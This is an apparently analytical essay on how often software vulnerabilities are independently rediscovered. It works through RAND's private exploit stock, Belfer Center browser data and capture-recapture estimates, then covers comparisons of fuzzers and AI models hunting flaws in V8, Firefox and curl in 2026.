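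| Release | Outside reporters | Flaws with a second finder | Mean days to patch | Implied rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, stable | 1,297 | 8.6% | 81 | 0.41 |
| Chromium, development | 198 | 4.3% | 12 | 1.29 |
| Firefox, stable | 413 | 9.3% | 74 | 0.48 |
| Firefox, development | 285 | 12.4% | 103 | 0.47 |

Atefi and colleagues wanted to use rediscovery to measure how hard a flaw is to find. If many people search and few of them find the same flaw, it must be hard to find. After the correction, people rediscovered flaws in Chromium's development releases, which mostly testers use, about three times as fast as flaws in its stable releases. The raw share of rediscovered flaws was lower in the development releases, but far fewer outsiders reported flaws in them, and Google patched those flaws in under a fortnight. In Firefox, the corrected rates are almost equal, although more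 outsiders reported flaws in the stable releases. Both comparisons support Atefi and colleagues' conclusion that flaws in stable releases are harder to find.

The corrected rates are too high to use as forecasts, though, because the formula assumes a steady pace and second reports cluster in the first few days. At 0.41 a year, people would rediscover a third of stable Chromium flaws within twelve months. A short observation window includes that early cluster but little of the slower period after it, so the rate of 1.29 for Chromium's development releases is probably the most overestimated of the four.

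To learn what happens over years, someone has to leave the flaws unfixed and wait.

### A private stock, up to fourteen years later

The group in the RAND study, which RAND calls BUSBY to protect its anonymity, had done more or less that. BUSBY finds zero-days and writes exploits for them. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart thought its stock was a fair stand-in for what a sophisticated state might hold.

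The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Three analysts took dates from the group's files, then spent 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw, searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the rest of the web to see whether anyone else had described it. A public post counted even if its writer thought the flaw was an ordinary bug. Some exploits chain several flaws together, and RAND treats such an exploit as dead once any one of its flaws is known.

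| Status in March 2016 | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that nobody maintains | 13 |
| Found by outsiders, with a patch or security notice | 69 |
| Described in public by outsiders, but not as a security flaw | 6 |
| Published by BUSBY itself | 8 |
| Gone from current versions because developers rewrote the code | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

RAND reports that about 40% of the exploits had become public, including the eight that BUSBY published itself. The other 75, or 36% of all the exploits, were made public by outsiders.

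Ablon and Bogart estimated how long a zero-day lasts from the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or known through outsiders. Outsiders had found 63 of them. The other 64 were still secret when the data ended, so their full lifetimes are unknown, and averaging only the completed lifetimes would give much too low an estimate. Assuming a constant discovery rate avoids this bias, because the rate is then the number of finds divided by the total time under observation. The 127 exploits were observed for a total of about 434 years, which gives a rate of 63/434, or 0.145 a year. The mean life is therefore 1/0.145, or 6.9 years, with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 8.8.

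### Three yearly rates from the same stock

At a rate of 0.145 a year, a flaw has a 13% chance of becoming public in its first year, but RAND publicised a collision rate of 5.7%.

The two figures come from different calculations. The calculation for the collision rate, as Ablon explained in a RAND presentation, starts with a stock of zero-days and adds new finds for 365 days. It then measures what share of the stock has become public, removes those flaws, and starts again. The collision rate is the median of these yearly shares.

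Most of the gap arises because this calculation includes more exploits, 192 compared with 127 for the mean life. The extra ones include exploits in unmaintained software, exploits in rewritten code and exploits whose status is uncertain. These enlarge the stock but can't count as collisions. Going by RAND's medians, they make up about 45% of the stock in a typical year. Excluding them raises the 5.7% figure to about 11%.

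Another part comes from new arrivals. An exploit that joins the stock a month before the yearly check has had only a month to become public, but it counts as much as one that has been there all year. (The eight exploits that BUSBY published itself work in the other direction, because RAND counts them among the dead.)

The median can also be misleading, especially over shorter periods, because finds come in bunches. In one early year, when the stock was small, nearly a quarter of it became public, while in the last year less than 1% did. The median for 90-day periods is 0.87%, whereas a steady 5.7% a year would give about 1.5%, and a rate of 0.145 a year would give 3.5%. For 30-day periods the median is zero, because in most months none of the stock became public.

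The 90-day figure of 0.87% is the share of the whole stock, old and new flaws together, that became public in a typical quarter. People have used it as if it described a new flaw. *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017), an article on how the American government decides which flaws to disclose, gives the risk of independent discovery "for the first ninety days" as less than one percent.

New flaws were in fact at greater risk than old ones. According to RAND's life table, outsiders found 26 of the 127 exploits in their first year, but only 10 of the 96 still under observation in their second. Allowing for those that dropped out of observation partway, a new exploit had a 21% chance of becoming public within a year. So one set of records gives three yearly figures:

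| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of a mixed stock becomes public in a typical year? | 6% |
| What is the chance in the first year, at the average rate over all years? | 13% |
| What share of new exploits became public in their first year? | 21% |

An agency that wants to know how quickly its stock of zero-days is shrinking might reasonably use the lowest estimate. The highest is the relevant one for someone who has just found a flaw and wonders whether others will publish it within the year.

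### Can these data yield a collision rate at all?

A more basic objection is that nobody could calculate a collision rate from this dataset, because measuring how often two parties find the same flaws requires knowing what both of them found. RAND had only one private stock and the public record. Foreign intelligence services, criminals and others a government worries about also keep their finds secret, so those finds appear in neither source.

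Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare against an adversary's stock but couldn't get one. They used public discoveries instead, assuming that public and secret searchers find roughly similar things. The body of the report calls this "a weak assumption", but the summary gives the 5.7% without that caveat. Clary notes that using public discoveries may overstate the risk, because American agencies and their rivals have different needs and may search in very different places. He also points out that it leaves out adversaries who steal a hacking tool and so don't have to rediscover the vulnerability themselves.

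As a criticism of what the report says about rival governments, I think the objection succeeds.

It does not affect the narrower measurement, the share of BUSBY's stock that outsiders made public. RAND observed that share directly, within the limits of a 45-minute search. Finds that others kept secret can only add to it, so it is a minimum for the share that anyone else had found.

Of the two competing rates, RAND mostly measured *d*, the rate at which people who publish or report flaws find them. The public record is the right place to check whether defenders would have found and fixed a flaw anyway, but it gives almost no information about *a*, the attackers' rate. The Belfer Center researchers mention one piece of direct evidence about a government's stock. Of five serious NSA flaws in a 2017 leak, someone else had already found and used one, and the software's maker had patched it. That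 would be a rediscovery rate of 20%, but the sample is only five flaws and was not random.

The stock itself is also open to doubt. BUSBY sells exploits, so it benefits if customers believe that exploits last. Outsiders can't check the data because RAND published only summaries. BUSBY withheld another 20 to 30 exploits as too sensitive, mostly recent ones connected with current operations. Those were presumably still secret, so leaving them out would make the collision rate too high, while any public mention that the analysts missed would make it too low.

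### Why the two studies differ

The Belfer Center team thought the gap was most striking at 90 days, when its rediscovery rates were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, against RAND's 0.87%. The Belfer rates are 11 to 23 times as high, but a better figure for RAND's flaws removes much of that difference. At the average rate, 3.5% of them would become public in 90 days, and at the higher rate of the first year, 5.6% would. A difference of roughly two to six times still needs explaining.

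The estimates differ partly because they count different things as a find. In the Belfer Center data, a private report to the software's maker is enough, and the maker's own staff can be the second finder. In RAND's data, the flaw has to become public. Stable Chromium flaws took 81 days to patch on average. If other software takes about as long, and an outsider finds one of BUSBY's flaws a month later and reports it privately, the announcement will usually come too late to count within 90 days. If the maker fixed a flaw without announcing it, RAND's analysts may never have learned that anyone else found it.

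The flaws differ too. The Belfer Center's sample contains only flaws that people or companies were willing to report, in popular open-source software that many others were searching at the time. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws they could turn into working exploits, in products from 64 makers, most often Microsoft. Some groups in this business avoid automated tools and read code by hand because they believe this leads them to flaws that others miss. RAND's data provide slight evidence that they may be right. Of the nine exploits that relied on flaws BUSBY had bought from outsiders, seven became public, compared with 36% of the whole stock.

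The two estimates also cover different lengths of time. The Belfer Center's covers the first weeks after a flaw is found, when a new tool or a recent publication may have sent several people to the same code. RAND followed some exploits for more than ten years, including long periods when perhaps nobody was looking. Neither team could have observed what the other did, because second reports stop when a flaw is fixed, and a private stock contains only flaws that its owner chose not to report.

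So neither estimate is a correction of the other. The Belfer Center's rates are the better guide to whether a serious, newly reported browser flaw will be reported again before it is patched, while RAND's life table is better for a flaw that a skilled team found by hand and kept.

### What one average rate hides

Both datasets also contain signs that some flaws are much easier to find than others. In the Belfer Center's Chrome data, about 20% of the rediscovered flaws (around 39 of 195) had two or more duplicates. If every flaw had been equally easy to find, duplicates would have fallen on flaws at random. Since 10.8% of flaws had at least one duplicate, the average number per flaw would then have been −ln(1 − 0.108), or 0.114, and only about 6% of the rediscovered flaws (11 of 195) would have had two or more. For Firefox and Android, the actual share was about 30%, against an expected 7%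 and 12%.

Some of this excess has other causes. Flaws that take longer to fix have more time to collect duplicates, and the researchers warn that people submitting under several names may have inflated these numbers. But difficulty very likely played some part.

In RAND's data, outsiders found exploits at a rate of about 0.23 a year in the first year and about half that afterwards. The mixture of easy and hard flaws described earlier would produce such a drop. Ablon and Bogart looked at the same pattern and judged that a constant rate was good enough, given how few exploits they had.

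A forecast based on one year of discoveries can be much too high. Suppose people find half of a program's flaws at a rate of 0.5 a year and the other half at 0.01. In the first year they find 39% of the easy half and 1% of the hard half, or 20% overall. Someone who sees only that year and assumes the overall rate stays constant will estimate it at 0.225 a year and predict that people will find 89% of the flaws within ten years. The true figure is 54%, because by then they will have found nearly all of the easy flaws but few of the hard ones.

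| Years | Half easy, half hard | Constant rate fitted to year one | RAND's exploits | Constant rate of 0.145 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 21% | 13% |
| 2 | 33% | 36% | 29% | 25% |
| 5 | 48% | 68% | 50% | 52% |
| 8 | 53% | 84% | 67% | 69% |
| 10 | 54% | 89% | 80% | 77% |

The RAND column stays close to the invented mixture for the first five years and then rises above it, so the real flaws were probably less sharply divided than the invented ones. The last rows are weak evidence because only seven exploits were still under observation after eight years, and three after nine. RAND's constant rate fits the middle years well but leaves out much of the risk in the first year.

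Mean lifetimes are even more fragile. In the invented program, easy flaws last two years on average and hard ones a hundred, so the overall mean is 51 years. A researcher who watched for ten years and divided total observation time by the number of finds, as RAND did, would report 10.6 years. Ten years of data contain almost no information about how long the hard flaws will last, so the estimate relies on the assumption that flaws are found at a constant rate. RAND's mean of 6.9 years depends on the same assumption, since half of the exploits were still secret when the data ended. The median, 5.1 years, depends on it much less.

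The same problem arises when somebody applies a published rate to flaws from a new source, such as an AI system. In the invented program, people find 20% of all flaws within a year. But other people would have found 39% of the AI system's discoveries in that time if it finds the easy flaws, and only 1% if it finds the hard ones. The most direct way to learn which flaws it finds, and so which rate applies, is to search the same code with another method.

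## A fuzzer and an AI agent on the same JavaScript engine, 2026

Google uses two automated tools every day to look for flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They are Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, and Big Sleep, an agent built on a large language model. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared what the two tools reported over six months. Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. In separate experiments, the overlap was roughly 60%.

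Samuel Groß, first author on the paper that introduced Fuzzilli, works at Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days. Google runs both tools, and comparing them comes close to a direct test of whether a fuzzer would have found an AI system's discoveries anyway.

### How the two tools search

Fuzzilli generates JavaScript programs and runs them in the engine to see whether any make it fail. Groß, Koch and colleagues aimed it at flaws in just-in-time compilers, which turn JavaScript into fast machine code while a page is running (*FUZZILLI*, 2023). Many copies of the fuzzer run continuously on V8, and the first of them usually start testing a code change within a few hours.

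Big Sleep reads the code instead. In an early trial on the database program SQLite, Project Zero (2024) gave the agent recent code changes and the programmers' notes on them, and asked it to review the program. Project Zero reasoned that a recently fixed flaw probably has a similar one elsewhere, so the fix gives the agent a definite place to start. On V8, Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the new changes, and writes a test program to demonstrate any flaw it finds.

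Both tools report to Chrome's bug tracker through ClusterFuzz, whose repeated reports had inflated the Belfer Center's first estimates.

### From 757 reports to 82 vulnerabilities

The count runs from April, when Big Sleep's daily search of V8 began, to September 2026. Which tool comes out ahead depends on what one counts:

| Reports, April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
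| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned V8's configuration. For example, a mechanism that should have blocked unsafe settings did not yet work properly. These were real faults, but they had little effect on security. Counting only vulnerabilities puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

Most of that lead comes from duplicate reports. For example, on 11 May, ClusterFuzz filed one of Fuzzilli's reports and assigned it to an engineer. ClusterFuzz closed it later that day, before any developer had acted on it, because the test program no longer made V8 fail. Groß thinks the report probably duplicated another one, which ClusterFuzz missed because the two crashes left slightly different traces, and that fixing the flaw under the other report resolved this one too.

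He therefore counted a report as actionable only if nobody had marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, and at least one fix referred to it. About 21% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports were actionable, compared with 47% of Big Sleep's. The rest of Fuzzilli's reports were not necessarily false alarms, since a fuzzer can find the same real flaw many times.

Groß calls the final result roughly a tie. If two equally productive tools made 82 finds between them, chance alone would make their totals differ by eight or more over 40% of the time. He doesn't compare the two systems' costs because nobody has tuned either one to find flaws as cheaply as possible.

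### Why the tracker shows too little overlap

Groß warns that comparing reports in the tracker tends to underestimate the overlap. The way the tools work suggests several reasons.

If Fuzzilli finds a new flaw and an engineer fixes it before Big Sleep examines that code, Big Sleep can no longer find the flaw, though it might well have done so the next day. The same short window for rediscovery limited the Belfer Center's counts, but here the company that fixes the flaw also runs both tools.

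Even when both tools find the same flaw, the match can go unnoticed. Their test programs may crash V8 in different places, so ClusterFuzz may treat one flaw as two. The definition of "actionable" also makes matches less likely to be counted, because the second report of a flaw is likely to be marked as a duplicate or to have no fix of its own. The flaw then counts for only one tool, often the quicker one, so the 37 and the 45 partly reflect which tool found a flaw first.

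For the second estimate, Project Zero ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. The experiments tested what Groß calls "theoretical overlap", meaning whether both approaches could find a flaw, regardless of whether both had reported it. This estimate therefore doesn't depend on which tool finds a flaw first. It also uses a different sample, since most of the period came before Big Sleep's daily search began.

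Experiments on known flaws can also mismeasure the overlap. A language model's training data may include the published fix, and a researcher who knows where the flaw is can easily make the search too narrow. Either would make the overlap too high. The overlap could also be too low, because a tool that failed might have found the flaw with more time.

The 60% figure is more relevant to whether a flaw would have been found anyway, but it doesn't measure how long that would have taken, and a fuzzer that can find a flaw may still need a year to do it.

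Groß concludes that, whichever figure is right, a substantial portion of the vulnerabilities were discoverable by only one of the two approaches. Their designs suggest which kinds each would miss. A fuzzer detects a flaw only when it has a visible effect, such as a crash. It therefore tends to miss logic bugs, in which software breaks its own implicit rules but keeps running. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that, of four ways to find such bugs with language models, the simplest worked best. (An oracle here is an automatic check that something has gone wrong.) Big Sleep's configuration faults are another example of what can be found by reading. An agent that reads changes one at a time would be more likely to miss flaws that appear only when several features interact in an order no reviewer would think of. A fuzzer can find those by running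 enormous numbers of programs.

### Frogs in a pond

We can also use the overlap to estimate how many flaws both tools missed. One tool's record is a poor guide to this. *STADS* (2018) cites an argument by Hamlet and Taylor that, however long a fuzzer runs without finding a vulnerability, its user can't say with any confidence that none exists. With two tools, we can check what share of the flaws found by one were also found by the other.

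This is capture-recapture, which Geer explained with frogs. Someone catches 41 frogs in a pond, puts bands on them and lets them go. A week later he catches 62 frogs, and six of them have bands. If the banded frogs have mixed with the rest, the share with bands in the second catch should be about the same as in the whole pond:

6/62 = 41/N, so N = 41 × 62 / 6 = 424 frogs.

If the first sample contains n₁ animals, the second contains n₂, and m animals are in both, the estimated population size is N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

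The estimate is unstable when m is small. It would be 508 with five banded frogs instead of six, and 363 with seven, so one banded frog fewer changes the estimate more than one extra. Geer recommends a corrected version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 377 frogs.

Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* applies the same reasoning to two parties who search for bugs independently. Software engineers had used the method since at least 1993, when Vander Wiel and Votta studied whether reviewers at Bell Labs could estimate how many design errors they had all missed. But in 2015 Geer knew of nobody who had tried it on zero-days.

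For V8, n₁ is 37 and n₂ is 45. To get m, we have to know what the overlap is a share of. The most natural reading of "25% overlap" is a share of all the distinct vulnerabilities that either tool found. If both tools found 16, there are 37 + 45 − 16 = 66 distinct vulnerabilities, and 16 is 24% of 66. But people also use the word for a share of one tool's finds, and this changes the answer considerably:

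| Overlap as a share of | Found by both, at 25% | Estimated N | Found by both, at 60% | Estimated N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct finds | 16 | 104 | 31 | 54 |
| Big Sleep's 45 | 11 | 151 | 27 | 62 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 185 | 22 | 76 |

On the first reading, an overlap of 25% implies an estimated 104 vulnerabilities, of which the two tools together found 66 and missed 38 (37%). An overlap of 60% implies an estimated 54, of which they found 51 and missed three (6%).

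The 60% columns are only illustrative, because that overlap comes from a different set of vulnerabilities. They show that a useful estimate of the remaining flaws requires a fairly precise figure for the overlap. Even if 16 were exactly right and every assumption of the method held, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of about 74 to 130.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how many of Big Sleep's 45 vulnerabilities Fuzzilli also found. On the first reading, it found 16, or 36%. With an overlap of 60%, it would have found 31, or 69%. On the other readings, the share could be as low as 20%. In every case, the fuzzer could find a sizeable share of the agent's vulnerabilities, but far from all of them.

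### What happens when the assumptions fail

The method makes three assumptions that don't hold for V8: every frog is equally easy to catch, the first catch doesn't affect the second, and no frogs arrive or leave in between.

*Equal findability.* Suppose a program has 200 flaws in two groups of 100. Each tool finds 50 flaws in one group and 5 in the other, so each finds 55. What matters is whether the tools are good at the same group:

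| | Expected finds in common | Estimated N | True N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group is easy for both tools | 25 | 120 | 200 |
| Each tool's easy group is the other's hard one | 5 | 605 | 200 |

If both tools keep finding the same easy flaws, the overlap is large and the program looks nearly clean. If they find different flaws because they have different strengths, the pool of flaws looks enormous. A fuzzer and a language model probably do have somewhat different strengths, which would make the estimate N too high. But some flaws are presumably easy for both, which would make N too low, and 37 and 45 finds are too few to show which effect is larger.

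Geer cites Vander Wiel and Votta's remedy of sorting the flaws into groups of similar difficulty and estimating each group separately. This works only if every group includes some flaws that more than one searcher found. If two tools find no logic bugs in common, for example, the method can't estimate how many logic bugs there are.

The formula assumes that the samples are independent. When engineers fix a flaw after the first report, they break this assumption, as if the biologist had kept the banded frogs instead of releasing them. The overlap shrinks and N comes out too high. If engineers fixed every reported flaw instantly, there would be no overlap, and the formula would give an infinite number of flaws. Unrecognised duplicates also make N too high, like frogs that have lost their bands.

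Shared methods could have the opposite effect and make N too low. According to Google, the Chrome security team has used language models since 2023 to improve its fuzzing. If a fuzzer and an agent both benefit from similar models, they may find more of the same flaws than two unrelated tools would.

The estimate assumes a closed population, meaning that nothing joins or leaves between the two catches. V8's flaws don't meet this condition, because developers add code all the time, which can introduce flaws, and every fix removes one. Suppose a pond has 100 frogs, and 50 of them have bands. Before the second catch, half of the banded frogs and half of the others leave, and 50 new frogs arrive. The pond still holds 100 frogs, but only 25 have bands. A catch of 40 will then contain about 10 banded frogs, and the estimate is 50 × 40 / 10 = 200. That is twice the number in the pond on either day,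 and more than the 150 frogs that were ever in it.

Most of these failures make N too high when it is calculated from the tracker's 25%. The experiments avoid some of them, so an estimate based on their 60% is probably less inflated. But that estimate could be too low, because both tools find the easy flaws.

N counts only flaws that at least one of the tools had some chance of finding. Counting those more carefully won't reveal flaws that neither tool can detect. Both tools' reports go through a system that sorts crashes, so flaws that never cause a crash are probably rare in both samples. A small N would therefore be compatible with the argument in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that there are always more vulnerabilities to find.

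### New code and old code

Fuzzilli and Big Sleep both search newly added code for flaws, often within a day of the change. Nobody has had much time to search that code, so it still contains both the flaws that a fuzzer can find easily and those that are hard for it to find.

The easy flaws in old code are mostly gone, so any that an agent finds there are more likely to be of a kind that fuzzers are bad at finding. Groß mentions that hundreds and sometimes thousands of new bugs have recently been found in software that had already been heavily fuzzed, as one would expect if language models find flaws that fuzzers missed. The overlap for old flaws could therefore be well below 25%, and it would be a mistake to apply either of his figures to an old flaw like Copy Fail.

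V8 is also unusual in having a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines. Groß leaves other software to future work. If nobody fuzzes a project, the chance that a fuzzer would have found the bugs an agent found there is zero, however easy they are to find.

### Three models on three projects

A fuzzer and a language model work so differently that it is not surprising when they find different bugs. The overlap between two language models is harder to predict. Geer had suggested having at least three independent teams test the same target, and in November 2026 the security vendor Echo published a similar test using AI models. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the results.

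Echo gave three models the same code, framework for hunting flaws and validation process. They were Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3, a model from the company Z.ai that anyone can download. The code came from three widely used open-source projects, which Echo hasn't named because it is still disclosing the flaws.

The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues:

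| Found by | Issues |
|---|---|
| One model only | 100 |
| Two models | 20 |
| All three models | 1 |

Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, said that a defender who relies on one model might never see a flaw that an attacker is about to exploit with another. The table allows a rough estimate of that risk. It lists 100 issues found by only one model, 20 found by two and 1 found by all three, which makes 143 finds, or about 48 per model. Any two models shared about eight issues on average. So if an attacker found an issue with one of these models, a defender using another had about a one in six chance of finding it too.

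With three searches we can also estimate how many issues all of them missed. Ecologists do this when they count species, and *STADS* treats software testing as the same kind of problem. The usual formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao, relies on the rarest finds. If many issues turned up once and few turned up twice, there are probably many more that never turned up.

To see where it comes from, suppose there are N issues and each model independently finds each of them with probability *p*. The expected numbers are then:

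- missed by all three models: N(1 − *p*)³
- found by exactly one: 3N*p*(1 − *p*)²
- found by exactly two: 3N*p*²(1 − *p*)

If we square the second number and divide by the third, *p* cancels in the right places and we get 3N(1 − *p*)³, which is three times the number missed. Write f₁ for the issues found once and f₂ for those found twice. The number missed is then about f₁²/(3f₂). Chao's formula for any number of searches *k* is

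N = (issues found) + ((*k* − 1)/*k*) × f₁²/(2f₂),

and with three searches it gives 121 + (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20), or about 288. The models would have missed 167 issues, more than they found.

The same statistical model implies that *p* is 1/6 and that the three AI models should have 288 × (1/6)³, or 1.3, issues in common, compared with the one they had. The headline result, a single issue in common among 121, is therefore about what we would expect if the three had identical abilities and each found a random sixth of the pool, so it isn't evidence that they are good at different things.

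Separating those explanations would require running the same model twice. If two runs of Claude Mythos 5.1 also shared only a sixth of their finds, switching models would add no more than a second run would. Saggie's interpretation would be right if the two runs shared most of their finds, and it would then matter a great deal which model each side uses. Mitchell doesn't report a repeat run, but he does report that no model led on all three projects, which hints at real differences between them. Running the models also cost anywhere from about $22 for GLM-5.3 to $303 for Claude Mythos 5.1, so the search effort may not have been equal.

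### How false positives create missing flaws

Chao's formula is very sensitive to false positives because it squares the number of issues found only once, and most false positives fall in that group. Two models can easily find the same real flaw, but they are less likely to report the same nonexistent one.

If 25 of the 100 single finds are false, the total found drops to 96 and the estimate drops to 96 + 75²/60, or about 190. If 50 are false, the total drops to 71 and the estimate to 71 + 50²/60, or about 113. Those 50 false positives would have added 175 flaws to the estimate, 50 directly and 125 that no model reported.

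Echo says it had already removed false positives, but the 121 are still only potential issues. The models rated 55 of them high or critical, and Echo's automated tests confirmed 31 of those 55 as high severity. The other 24 aren't necessarily false, because a flaw can be real but less serious than a model rated it. In one case, GLM-5.3 rated an issue critical, Claude Mythos 5.1 rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as documented behaviour. After testing, Echo rated it low.

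In that case, GPT-5.6 Sol had noticed the behaviour but didn't consider it a vulnerability, so a count of reported flaws would miss the overlap. If this happens often, the models notice more of the same things than their reports suggest, and 288 is too high for this reason as well.

Differences in difficulty bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If some issues are hard for every model, Chao's formula gives a minimum, because it infers the number of unseen issues from those that were easy enough to find. Since the size of the error in each direction is unknown, the figure of 288 is best treated as a worked example.

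False positives also distort the one-in-six chance that a defender's model finds what an attacker's model found. If half of the issues found by only one model are false, each model found about 31 real issues instead of 48, and the chance rises to about one in four. Both estimates assume one attacker and one defender, each using one model. When hundreds of people use such models on the same project, they can file many duplicate reports even if any two of them find few of the same issues.

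## Firefox and curl, 2026: what happens when stronger models search the same code

Developers usually fix the flaws one search finds rather than leave them in place for a second tool to look for. Months later, somebody searches the same code again with a newer model. The Firefox browser and curl, a data-transfer program that runs inside most phones, cars and servers, both went through several such rounds in 2026. The newer model's search found twelve times as many flaws in Firefox as the search before it, while the same model found one flaw in curl.

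### Firefox: 22 flaws, then 271

In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 search Firefox for two weeks, starting with the JavaScript engine. The model reported its first flaw there after twenty minutes, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). While the researchers were checking and filing that flaw, the model produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged the researchers to send everything without checking each case first. In all, they scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. These contained 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

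Mozilla then built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Many copies of a model work in parallel. Each searches one file and writes a test to demonstrate any flaw it finds. Engineers first ran the system with Opus 4.6 and later switched to Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla credits the newer model with finding.

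The jump from 22 to 271 therefore isn't a clean comparison of two models. Mozilla credits its own improved methods as well as the models, and it aimed the search at files that its engineers and automated signals had flagged. The 271 may also understate what Mythos Preview can find. Mozilla used an early version, according to the announcement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that an early version was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, at least on tests that mostly measure the ability to write exploits.

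Bug counts and CVE counts are not interchangeable. Mozilla's 271 are separate bugs, but for Firefox 150 it grouped them with 45 others from its own searches, which used fuzzers, manual inspection and other models, and covered all 316 with three CVEs. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview had found roughly 308 of the 423.

Mozilla rates a flaw "high" based on the kind of crash it causes, assuming that an attacker with enough effort might be able to exploit it. Mozilla generally doesn't build an exploit to check, so a "high" rating doesn't mean that anyone has shown how to attack the flaw. An attacker would usually need to combine several such flaws to take over the browser.

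According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla also wrote that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw it had seen. That doesn't mean a human would have found them. Two of the flaws Mozilla published as examples were 15 and 20 years old, and skilled people had been searching the browser all that time. At the 2025 pace, Mozilla would have needed about 11 months to fix 271 bugs, and it would have fixed a different set of bugs.

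Large batches of fixes continued with Firefox 159, released on 27 October with 167 security patches (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, all of which Mozilla rated as high severity (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). The model also showed that 30 known flaws were more serious than previously thought, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). The severity figures for Firefox 159 below come from Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026).

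| Search or release | Flaws | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 (April) | 271 | 180 |
| Firefox 159, all finders (October) | 167 | 108 |
| GPT-6 Cyber (announced in November) | 81 | 81 |

The last two rows may overlap, because some of the 81 could be among the 167. Comparing CVE counts would also give the wrong trend, because Mozilla has changed how it assigns them. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) reports that each internally found memory-safety bug now gets its own advisory, so the 316 bugs that shared three CVEs in April might have had 316 in October. Mozilla has also released versions more often since September, so each one covers less time.

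### Estimating a pool by emptying it

Searching code, fixing the bugs found and searching again resembles the second of Geer's frog-counting methods, in which the biologist keeps the frogs caught. If the first hunt yields n₁ frogs and the second yields n₂, the estimated total is N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂). This formula assumes that the biologist catches the same share *p* of the frogs present each time. Then n₁ = *p*N and n₂ = *p*(N − n₁) = n₁ − *p*n₁, so *p* = (n₁ − n₂)/n₁ and N = n₁/*p*.

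If she catches 80 frogs on her first hunt and 60 on her second, each hunt catches a quarter of the frogs present. The pond held 6,400/20 = 320 frogs at first, and 180 are left.

Everything depends on the second hunt being exactly as good as the first. Suppose the pond really did hold 320 frogs and the first hunt caught 80, but the biologist comes back with a different net:

| Share caught by the second hunt | Second catch | Estimated N |
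|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 200 |
| 25% | 60 | 320 |
| 30% | 72 | 800 |
| 33% | 80 | infinite |
| 50% | 120 | −160 |

If the second net catches 30% of the remaining frogs instead of 25%, the estimate more than doubles. If it catches more than *p*/(1 − *p*) of them, where *p* is the share the first net caught, the second catch is larger than the first even though fewer frogs remain, and the formula gives a negative number. Here that threshold is one third. For the two Claude searches of Firefox, which found 22 and then 271 flaws, the formula gives 22²/(22 − 271), or about minus two flaws.

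The number of vulnerabilities a search finds is the number present multiplied by the share it detects. If a second search finds more than the first, the share detected rose by a larger factor than the number present fell, but the larger count doesn't show how many vulnerabilities there were or how many remain.

### One flaw in curl, then 48 others

In the eight to ten months before Mythos Preview searched curl, scans by other AI tools (AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security) had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, gives these figures and describes what happened next on the blog page *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

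He had been promised access to the model, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the scan for him. The report, which arrived on 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and very few of these were false positives.

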